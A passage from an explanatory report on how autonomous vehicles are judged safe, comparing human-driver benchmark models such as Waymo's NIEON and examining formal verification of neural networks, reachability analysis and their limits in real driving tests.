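The alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the other vehicle's path and brakes in proportion to the danger. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its constants, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s² and an assumed 7 m/s² for the other vehicle. If the two paths conflict and both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the model starts braking gently when the gap is less than about 40 metres. This is almost the same as the more cautious RSS distance, although several of the constants differ.

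In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the constants in the carmakers' model, although the carmakers' own safety framework gives some background. They tested both models on 38 cut-ins from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, all near-crashes in which the driver avoided a collision by braking. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and kept the car at constant speed until the model triggered braking. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

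The carmakers' model braked in 34 cases. In 27 of them it braked later than the human driver, and the median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed three times, and all three crashes involved vehicles moving sideways quickly. The crashes happened because the model's reaction time is fixed at 1.15 seconds, whereas real drivers react faster when a situation is more urgent. In 1.15 seconds, a vehicle drifting at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 metres, but one swerving at 2 m/s moves 2.3 metres and is well into the lane.

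The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 cases, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one case it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. Mattas, Albano and colleagues had applied both models to ordinary German motorway traffic in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). Olleja and colleagues report that Mattas's team found the Fuzzy Safety Model often reacted to vehicles that never left their lane.

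The sample contains only events in which the human driver did not crash, which is slightly unfair to the carmakers' model. But only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes, so including them would have made little difference. The sample is also small and leaves out drivers who steered to safety. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that either model represents a competent and careful driver. A car could match the carmakers' model and still crash where ordinary people don't, or fail the test set by the other model because of a crash that no human driver would have avoided.

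### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has its own model of a good driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses NIEON to help decide whether software is ready to drive without a human. The tests cover emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light.

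NIEON's response time comes from recordings of human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. It follows a straight line:

response time = c + m × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop, so the modelled driver reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. The carmakers' model does not account for this urgency. Waymo then runs the model with braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, which no real driver can do. The modelled driver is also always attentive, unlike any human. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON removed 84% of the risk of serious injury when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the reconstructions included only crashes that real drivers had failed to avoid.

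Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering c, which is like choosing a quicker driver from the human population. Because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to suffer severe injuries, it uses a lower c for them than for vehicles.

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. It divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software could have no more collisions or serious-injury events than NIEON, a model of a human driver. A collision between vehicles counted as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for child pedestrians and 10% for other people outside a car.

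The software met the standard. Kusano and colleagues don't publish the margins or the values of c, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the test was. The software could pass despite crashing in a scenario that NIEON handled, as long as it did well enough in others in the same group. Because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, the result can't be turned into a crash rate.

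Waymo checked the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies, and required at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. It had built the scenario list from crash data, earlier tests and a systematic analysis of possible conflicts, and it checked the list against road tests. It reviewed 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed while responding to someone else. The list had missed 106 of these cases (25%), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

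One software update shows how hard the scores are to interpret. The new version braked earlier and harder for a pedestrian crossing the road, whereas the old one had slowed slightly and passed close by. The new version had more simulated collisions, although Waymo considered it more cautious. The update also affected when NIEON began its own evasive manoeuvre, so the benchmark depended partly on the software it was used to assess.

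### Perception, caution and other people's mistakes

RSS takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, and IEEE 2846 explicitly leaves out errors in perception and prediction. A margin can cover small errors. If a car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s in the earlier example, the safe distance it calculates is about 2.4 metres too short. But no margin helps when the car misses an object or misinterprets it. Given the predictions that Uber's software made in Tempe, even a perfect safety formula would have indicated little danger.

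Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that developers can test perception separately on recorded data. They propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would then be enough to support their target of one death in a billion hours. Two systems that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if their failures were unrelated. But heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, so developers need data to determine how independent the systems' failures are. Waymo's tests include perception because they run the car's real software on recorded or simulated sensor readings.

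Safer gaps would have a serious drawback if they halved the number of cars a lane can carry, and long gaps also invite cut-ins. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) warns that an overly careful reference driver would make automated cars less useful. Supporters of RSS can reply that faster reactions allow shorter gaps. Cutting the response time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds reduces the 40-metre distance to 31 metres.

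The objection about drivers who break the rules is harder to answer. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares a crash caused by a reckless cut-in to one caused by a comet, since the automated car is not responsible for either, but reckless cut-ins are much more common. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says that expecting everyone to follow RSS is unrealistic, but that the rules are useful for working out who was responsible for a crash.

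RSS requires a car to avoid an accident it didn't cause if it can do so without causing another. But a following-distance rule doesn't protect a car that is hit from behind, as driverless cars are in most of their rear-end crashes. RSS is a good standard for assigning blame, but a regulator who wants to know how many people will be hurt also needs to know how other people drive.

A benchmark that begins with an emergency also does not assess the driving that led to it. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise scenario tests in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* for focusing on avoiding collisions rather than on good driving as a whole. In the Santa Monica crash, NIEON could help show whether an attentive driver would have hit the child who ran out, but not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

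### What is deduced, measured and chosen

All of these pass marks combine a calculation with measurements and value judgements.

| Pass mark | Deduced | Measured | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS following distance | The formula, and the proof that a car obeying it won't hit the car ahead | The car's braking and response time, and how hard other drivers brake | How hard a stop the car must allow for |
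| Regulation 157 cut-in rule | The time needed to brake to the other vehicle's speed | What braking and delay real systems can achieve | The required 6 m/s² and 0.35 seconds, and the exclusion of vehicles that cut in and brake |
| Regulation 157 driver models | Whether the modelled driver crashes in a given cut-in | Human reaction times, braking and wandering within the lane | Which drivers count as competent and careful |
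| Waymo's attentive driver | Where each manoeuvre takes the simulated car | Human response times and the risk of injury at each impact speed | The value of c, the injury thresholds and the grouping of scenarios |

The deduced parts are the most secure, and they stay true in any city and after any software update. The measurements need repeating when the brakes, tyres or traffic change. More data can inform the choices but can't settle them. Recordings might show that one driver in 1,000 brakes harder than 8 m/s² in an emergency, but whether a car may ignore that driver depends on how much risk and delay the public will accept.

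## Mathematical proofs about a neural network alone

An engineer can check a braking formula on paper, but not a neural network that steers or brakes using thousands or billions of weights. A developer who has the weights can still calculate the network's output for one input and, with more effort, prove bounds on its outputs for a whole set of inputs.

Verification programs, or verifiers, usually look for a counterexample, an input in the chosen set that breaks the required property (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). If a verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the property holds for every input in that set.

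### An interval and two neurons

Suppose a tiny network takes a car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane, x, and outputs how hard to brake, y. The distance runs from −1 metre (left) to 1 metre (right), and the network must never brake harder than 1.2 m/s². It has two neurons of the common ReLU type, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

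Interval arithmetic passes the whole range of x through the network at once. If x is between −1 and 1, each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property. The network's braking output never actually exceeds 1 m/s². The bound is loose because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 together, which would require the car to be a metre to the left and a metre to the right at the same time.

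Cutting the range at zero solves the problem.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Every possible x lies in one of the two halves, so y never exceeds 1. Cutting at 0.5 instead would lower the bound only to 1.5.

This works well for one input, but the number of pieces multiplies with each added input. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces gives 100,000 combinations. A colour image of 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and just halving each of them gives 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ combinations, far too many to check.

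### Exact solvers

Another approach is to split the problem into cases by which neurons are active. A ReLU is either active, when it passes its input on, or inactive, when it outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, can search for a counterexample. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

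The solver in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids splitting the problem into an active and an inactive case for most neurons. It starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons, for example by giving one an input of −3 and an output of 2. It then repairs these neurons one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after that neuron has needed five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of the rest.

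"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests the solver on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. It scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead under the specified conditions. For another property, it found a counterexample that confirmed a flaw seen in simulations. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

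Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a ReLU network can encode a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives, such as "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with alternatives a, b and c:

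1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

This equals 1 if at least one alternative is true and 0 if none is. Adding the results for all clauses gives the number satisfied, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when the output can reach the total number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and the ones that engineers train may be much easier to verify. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

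### Linear bounds and branching

Most of this speed comes from better bounds. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons in the braking example as independent, although both depend on the same x. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps x in the calculation by replacing each neuron with two straight lines, one above its output and one below.

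*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lines for a ReLU. If its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l) and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. In the braking example, the upper lines for the two neurons are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. x cancels in their sum, which is exactly 1, so CROWN proves the property without cutting the range.

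The lower lines are α₁x and −α₂x. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the lines cancel and give a lower bound of 0, which is exact. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the bound is x, which can be as low as −1. That bound is valid but nearly useless, so a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

Straight lines also leave gaps. At x = 0, each upper line gives 0.5 although the neuron outputs 0. These gaps build up from layer to layer. When the final bound is too loose, the verifier picks a neuron that could be in either state, treats the two states as separate problems and computes new bounds for each. Earlier versions of CROWN could not make full use of the limits that such a split places on the inputs. Wang and colleagues add the split to the calculation as a weighted penalty and adjust the weights to tighten the bound. On a graphics processor, this was up to 1,000 times faster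 than branching with a conventional linear-programming solver.

With enough time, this process gives a definite answer. If it stops early, the bound is still valid, but a bound outside the permitted range doesn't show whether the network is safe.

### From competition networks to driving networks

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest contest, held in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on five sets of networks. A proof here usually shows that small changes to an image do not alter the network's answer.

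| Networks | Size | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 parameters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | 52 × 52-pixel images | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |

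Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, yet the winning tool solved all 18 of the VGG16 problems, some of which let only a single pixel change. The transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The traffic sign results are the most worrying for drivers, since no tool proved any case. One of the sign networks recognises 96% of German test images correctly, but that accuracy is little evidence of how it responds when somebody searches for the worst small change to an image.

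The networks that drive cars are much larger than the transformers in the competition, which have two or three layers. Nvidia has run its driving model, Alpamayo, on vehicles, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) lists 27 transformer blocks in the part that processes images and 36 in the part that produces steering and acceleration, in addition to a language model. The complete model needs more memory than ordinary graphics cards have, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). No result in the competition comes close to proving a property of a network like this from camera image to steering command.

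Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers trained this way that get about 84% of test images right. A verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct for 60–66% of images when each pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. With training for changes of 8 levels, accuracy fell to 57% and the share of images with a proof fell to 35%. An engineer would be unlikely to accept such low accuracy in a car for the sake of a proof.

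Verifiers are also software and have bugs. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT and one from the winner. It recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using an AI coding assistant. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This may be an advance, but the rules accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

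People outside these teams have had less success. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a 234,136-parameter network to find the centre of a Lego road for a small robot car. They managed to install four verifiers through one common interface, but three stopped with errors and the fourth gave no answer. When pixel values changed by 0.001 on a normalised scale, a fifth tool bounded the network's estimate of the centre between columns 9 and 107 of a 112-column image. Bukhari and colleagues concluded that the network was sensitive to small changes, but loose bounds could give the same range even if the network's output was perfectly steady.

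### Stating what to prove

The other difficulty is writing down a property worth proving, and faster verifiers would not help with that. The usual choice is local robustness. Given an image that the network handles correctly, the network must give the same answer for every image in a surrounding "ball", where each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount, ε. The competition uses this property so much because its definition is short and precise.

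Fog, however, changes an image greatly, and it changes neighbouring pixels together. If fog brightens a dark patch of road from 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel changes by 0.3, about 76 times the ε of 1/255 in the transformer problems. Enlarging the ball to include the foggy image would also include huge numbers of images that no camera could produce, such as pure static. A network may well fail on some of those even if it handles fog correctly.

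Proofs that a network's answer stays constant under small changes to an image also cover only images close to those already collected. Khlaaf and Ryan object that nobody can list all the future images around which the answer should stay constant, and find it unclear what safety claim such proofs would support. A proof that a network still recognises one photographed pedestrian after tiny pixel changes doesn't cover images of other pedestrians, because no formula defines the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

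A specification can be wrong even when the network has only five inputs, each with a clear meaning. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so the proof attempt had revealed a mistake in the requirement.

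One way around the problem is to train a second network to recognise the condition that cannot be written down. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next point for the car to steer towards. Its developers wanted to prove that it never steers far left when the road bends right, but they could not define a right-hand bend in terms of pixels. The researchers therefore trained a small extra network to recognise right-hand bends from the values in the main network's last layers. They then proved that no combination of those values, within the ranges seen in training, could make the small network detect a right-hand bend while the main network steered far left.

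The proof holds only if the extra network recognises right-hand bends correctly, which the researchers could check only on labelled images. It also needs a monitor in the car to warn when the values leave the ranges seen in the training data, which came from one stretch of German motorway. Even then, the researchers could not prove that the car never steers straight on in a right-hand bend. For the property "there is a vehicle in the next lane", the extra network did little better than chance, probably because the last layers no longer contained that information.

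### Fog, night and low sun in a simulator

Another way is to describe a single disturbance well. Ghalan and colleagues did this for their simulated steering networks by recording pairs of images from the same position in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One image in each pair is clear, and the other shows fog, night or low sun at full strength. A number s between 0 and 1 blends them:

image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

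The verifier then has one unknown, s, in place of thousands of pixels, so splitting its range works again. Ghalan and colleagues split it into 16 pieces at each position and used CROWN to bound the steering in each piece. With only four pieces, one bound was 7% over the limit.

Two networks were trained on a highway and two on an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned from clear images only, and the other from clear images and all three disturbances. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They only steer, while a conventional controller holds the car at 20 mph.

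The limit comes from geometry. On a car with wheelbase L travelling at speed v, a constant steering error e changes the heading at a rate of ve/L. After T seconds the car has drifted v²eT²/(2L) sideways. Setting this equal to the 0.668-metre margin on each side of the car gives

e = 2 × L × 0.668 / (v² × T²)

With L = 3.005 metres, v = 8.94 m/s and T = 1.85 seconds, the car can tolerate a steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The verifier compares this limit with the average change in the network's steering over the whole route, relative to its steering in clear conditions. It does not issue a certificate if any choice of strengths, which may vary by position, could push the average over the limit.

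Ghalan and colleagues also drove three laps for each combination of network and condition. The table omits the clear condition, for which the proof gives no result to compare with the laps.

| Road and training | Condition | Result of driving | Furthest from lane centre | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear images only | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.40 m | Certified |
| | Night | Left lane | – | Refused |
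| | Low sun | Left lane | – | Refused |
| Highway, all conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.11 m | Certified |
| | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.26 m | Certified |
| | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.16 m | Certified |
| Arterial, clear images only | Fog | Left lane | – | Refused |
| | Night | Left lane | – | Refused |
| | Low sun | Left lane | – | Refused |
| Arterial, all conditions | Fog | Stayed in lane | 0.59 m | Refused |
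| | Night | Stayed in lane | 0.30 m | Refused |
| | Low sun | Stayed in lane | 0.67 m | Certified |

All six highway verdicts match the driving results, as do four of the six for the arterial road. Each proof takes a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving the case in simulation. A developer could therefore repeat the proofs after every software update, but could not repeat a mileage count that often.

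In the two mismatches, the network drove cleanly but failed to get a certificate, because the proof covers conditions that the drive did not. No single strength of fog or night pushes these networks over the limit, but some patterns that vary along the road do, by 18% for fog and 21% for night. CARLA applies the same fog everywhere, so no lap could include such a pattern. Real fog is patchy, so refusing the certificate is more reasonable than it looks, though the worst pattern may be extremely unlikely. Further tests suggest that fog on this road is difficult. The researchers trained 16 more networks on all the conditions and drove 83 laps under a stricter standard. None of the networks passed, and every one that reached the fog test failed it.

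### Failures between the test cases

Ghalan and colleagues report that the arterial network trained only on clear images exceeded the steering-change limit at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but not at full strength. In fog, its average steering change peaked at 1.01 times the limit at s = 0.41 and was 0.69 times the limit at full strength. In low sun, it peaked at 1.87 times the limit at s = 0.60 and was 0.37 times the limit at full strength. A verifier that checked only full strength would have approved the network in both conditions.

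The result shows that checking only the end of a range is not enough, but not that the proof found a failure that driving had missed. The car left its lane in both fog and low sun, each at full strength, so an error at an intermediate strength can't explain those failures. More likely, the average steering change is a poor measure of whether a car will leave its lane. Nobody has yet tested driving at the intermediate strengths, which Ghalan and colleagues leave to future work.

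The average steering error could easily be within the limit even when the car would leave its lane. The 133 positions on the arterial route are about 1.6 seconds apart. If the error were three times the limit at ten positions in a row and zero everywhere else, the average would be only 0.23 of the limit, and this pattern would count as safe. But by the study's formula, the car would be out of its lane after about 1.1 seconds. The researchers first judged each network by its worst image, but changed to the average because the stricter test rejected networks that drove cleanly.

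A blended image also differs from an image of thinner fog. In the standard physical model, the contrast of an object falls exponentially with its distance. Suppose full-strength fog leaves 60% of the contrast at 20 metres and 22% at 60 metres. Fog of half the density would leave 77% and 46%, while a half-and-half blend leaves 80% and 61%. No value of s matches the thinner fog at both distances. A blend of day and night is even less realistic, because it combines weak sunlight with weak headlights.

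Ghalan and colleagues had tried the physical model and abandoned it. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to CARLA's own fog. The network could also react more strongly to the blends. A simple way to check would be to render fog in CARLA at several intermediate densities and compare the network's steering, but they don't report doing this.

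The limit also depends on test drives. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T, the time a steering error lasts, to the error at which highway laps began to fail, then used the same value on the arterial road. The highway results are therefore less impressive as predictions. The researchers reply that every highway verdict stays the same over a wide range of T, including the 1.5 seconds that human drivers typically take to react to a surprise.

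The arterial results are more sensitive to T because the limit depends on its square. If T were 1.5 seconds instead of 1.85, the worst patterns for the two refused networks would fall to about 0.8 of the limit, and both mismatches might disappear. But the clear-trained network's worst value for any single strength of fog would also fall, from 1.01 to 0.66 of the limit, even though that network left its lane on every foggy lap.

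## Mathematical proofs about the whole vehicle and its surroundings

To prove that a car stays in its lane, an engineer needs a description of the steering network, equations for how the car moves, and a model of what its camera or lidar will detect at every position on the road. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have argued about whether a proof based on such descriptions can establish anything about a physical machine.

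### Proof and the physical world

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack after its radar signals reflected off the moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used this false alarm to explain what a proof about software leaves out. A proof of correctness shows that a program meets its specification, but engineers base both on a model of the world. If the model includes missiles but not the moon, a program can meet its specification and still raise the alarm. Smith wanted to call such proofs "relative consistency" because they compare the program with its specification but do not compare either with the world.

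The specification may also fail to capture what its writer wanted. Smith imagines a program that splits a number into two factors, where the specification requires only that the two results multiply to give the original number. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, and its proof of correctness is valid.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, distinguished more sharply between algorithms and running programs. A proof can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine has physical effects, and Fetzer held that no proof could completely guarantee its performance, even in theory. An angry letter to the journal, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Nancy Leveson, who studies software accidents, later took a position close to Smith's. In a passage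 that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description, since the car worked as designed.

A better defence of proof, as Smith grants, is that it forces engineers to write down the model they rely on. They can then test each assumption. For instance, the proof about following distance assumes that the rear car will brake at or above a stated rate, which engineers can check on a test track.

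Attempting a proof can expose mistakes. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a simulated highway car with a neural controller. They proved that their model of the car never collides with the cars ahead or behind it in a single lane, however long it drives. In the process, they found that the task's written specification and simulator disagreed. After trying to fix the mismatch, they still found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to problems in the training simulator.

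This defence works less well for an assumption that nobody thinks to question. A proof about the Thule software would have needed a rule for which radar echoes indicate missiles. Someone reading that rule might have asked what else reflects radar, but Smith sees no reason to believe anyone would have thought of the moon.

### Can anyone model the road well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) revived the dispute by proposing that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. The approach needs a "world model" that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that other people can check.

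They argue that test results depend on assumptions too. A car might drive a million miles safely, but that record would no longer be a good guide to its safety if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. They cite bridges as an example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped reduce failures to below 0.4% per decade.

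Some critics say that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety claim relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They also suggest including the model's own errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

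(1 − ε)ⁿ

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for an hour of driving is only 96.5%. To support Mobileye's target of one death in a billion hours, ε would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion. Nobody can deduce ε, because it describes how often the world departs from the model. Measuring it directly would take about 3 billion hours of driving without a departure, by the rule of three, so the proof does not avoid the mileage problem.

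Engineers can do better than this by measuring the brakes, tyres and sensors separately and using a cautious model in which small errors do no harm. The disagreement is over how much these methods can achieve.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification can provide strong guarantees about physical systems. Dickson uses driverless cars as a test case because companies have invested heavily in them and lives depend on them, yet none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson compares them with NASA's Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal verification to check the landing software for internal faults, but not to prove that the landing itself would succeed. In one analysis that Dickson cites, computing and software account for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about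 80% of the risk. A proof also applies to a design, so somebody still has to show that a particular machine matches it. For a car, that would mean checking each vehicle's brakes, sensors and software version.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provable safety replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. Another commenter answered that engineers usually use measurements to fill the gaps between fundamental physics and practical models. The forecast about proofs was right, since AI systems now prove research-level theorems. But an engineer can't use a better theorem prover to find out which walls along a route will reflect a laser beam.

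### How reachability analysis works

Proofs about a moving vehicle usually use reachability analysis, which follows every state the vehicle could be in instead of simulating one drive at a time. A state might consist of the vehicle's position, speed and heading.

1. Choose a start set, such as every position within 0.4 metres of the lane centre.
2. Use a model of the sensor to find every reading it could produce from those positions.
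3. Bound the commands that the network could give in response to those readings.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle could reach by the next step.
5. Check whether this new set includes any unsafe state. If it doesn't, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

Suppose a network estimates a car's sideways distance x from the lane centre with an error e of up to 0.1 metres. At each step, the car moves back by half of the estimated distance, and wind or bumps can push it up to 0.05 metres either way, which is w. Then

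next x = x − 0.5 × (x + e) + w = 0.5x − 0.5e + w

A car that starts up to 0.4 metres from the centre is at most 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.3 metres away after one step, and at most 0.25 metres after two. The lane in the earlier steering example left a margin of 0.668 metres on each side, so this car stays in it. The analysis can stop after the first step because the new set lies entirely inside the start set, so the same calculation covers every later step.

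As with the bounds on a single network, the computed sets are usually too large. If the software treats the two x's in the first version of the equation as unrelated, the bound after one step is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.7 metres. This is outside the lane, although no real drive could end there. The excess tends to grow from step to step, because each step starts from the previous, already oversized set.

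The conclusion depends on the sensor model. If a reflection could cause an error of 0.8 metres in the estimate, the car could be 0.65 metres from the centre after one step and 0.775 after two, which is out of its lane. An analysis would show this if its sensor model included reflections, but without them it would still produce a valid proof that the car stays in its lane.

### Twelve controllers in real hallways

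Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested how well such proofs hold for a real vehicle. They trained neural networks to steer a small racing car along hallways, tried to prove that each network would avoid the walls, and then ran the networks on the car.

The networks took lidar distances as input and output a steering angle, while the motor ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The lidar model used only geometry. It calculated the length of each ray as the perpendicular distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular, and it assumed that every ray came back. The goal was to prove that, from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide, the car would drive for seven seconds through a right-angled turn without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. With ten lidar readings a second, the proof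 required about 70 rounds of the reachability loop.

The verifier, Verisig, kept the sets small by cutting the start strip into pieces 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres wide. Each piece took more than an hour on average, so a complete proof about seven seconds of driving took between 42 and 115 hours of processor time. The network accounted for about a tenth of this time. Most of it went into modelling the car's motion and the lidar, partly because a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls and each possibility had to be calculated separately.

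These controllers used 21 of the lidar's 1,081 rays. For a controller with 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces. It could not verify either of the two controllers with 61 rays.

Verisig verified seven of the twelve controllers with 21 rays. It ran out of time on four and crashed on one, so the five unverified controllers were not proved unsafe. Ivanov and colleagues then ran each controller ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The totals below are calculated from the results they list for each controller.

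| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five unverified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving when the surfaces were covered. But the unverified controllers did just as well in those runs, so the results are better evidence that the lidar model was fairly accurate in those conditions than that the verified controllers were safer.

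The verified controllers still crashed in six of their 70 covered runs. The proof rules out such crashes in the model, so each must have come from an inaccuracy in the model. Ivanov and colleagues attribute them to lidar faults that the covers had not eliminated. The proof makes it easier to find the cause of a crash, because a crash by an unverified controller could also come from an error in the network.

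With the surfaces uncovered, more rays bounced away without returning, and the car registered each missing ray as open space. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. One of the unverified controllers also crashed every time.

The verified group's lead of nine percentage points in the uncovered hallway could be due to chance, especially as the ten runs of each controller are not independent. The training algorithm explains the results better. Ivanov and colleagues used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, TD3 and DDPG, which train a network by trial and error. Each of the six controllers trained with TD3 drove safely in nine of its ten runs, including the one that Verisig could not verify. Of the six trained with DDPG, the two verified ones drove safely in two of their 20 runs, and the four unverified ones in 20 of their 40. The verified group did better overall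 only because five of its seven members were trained with TD3.

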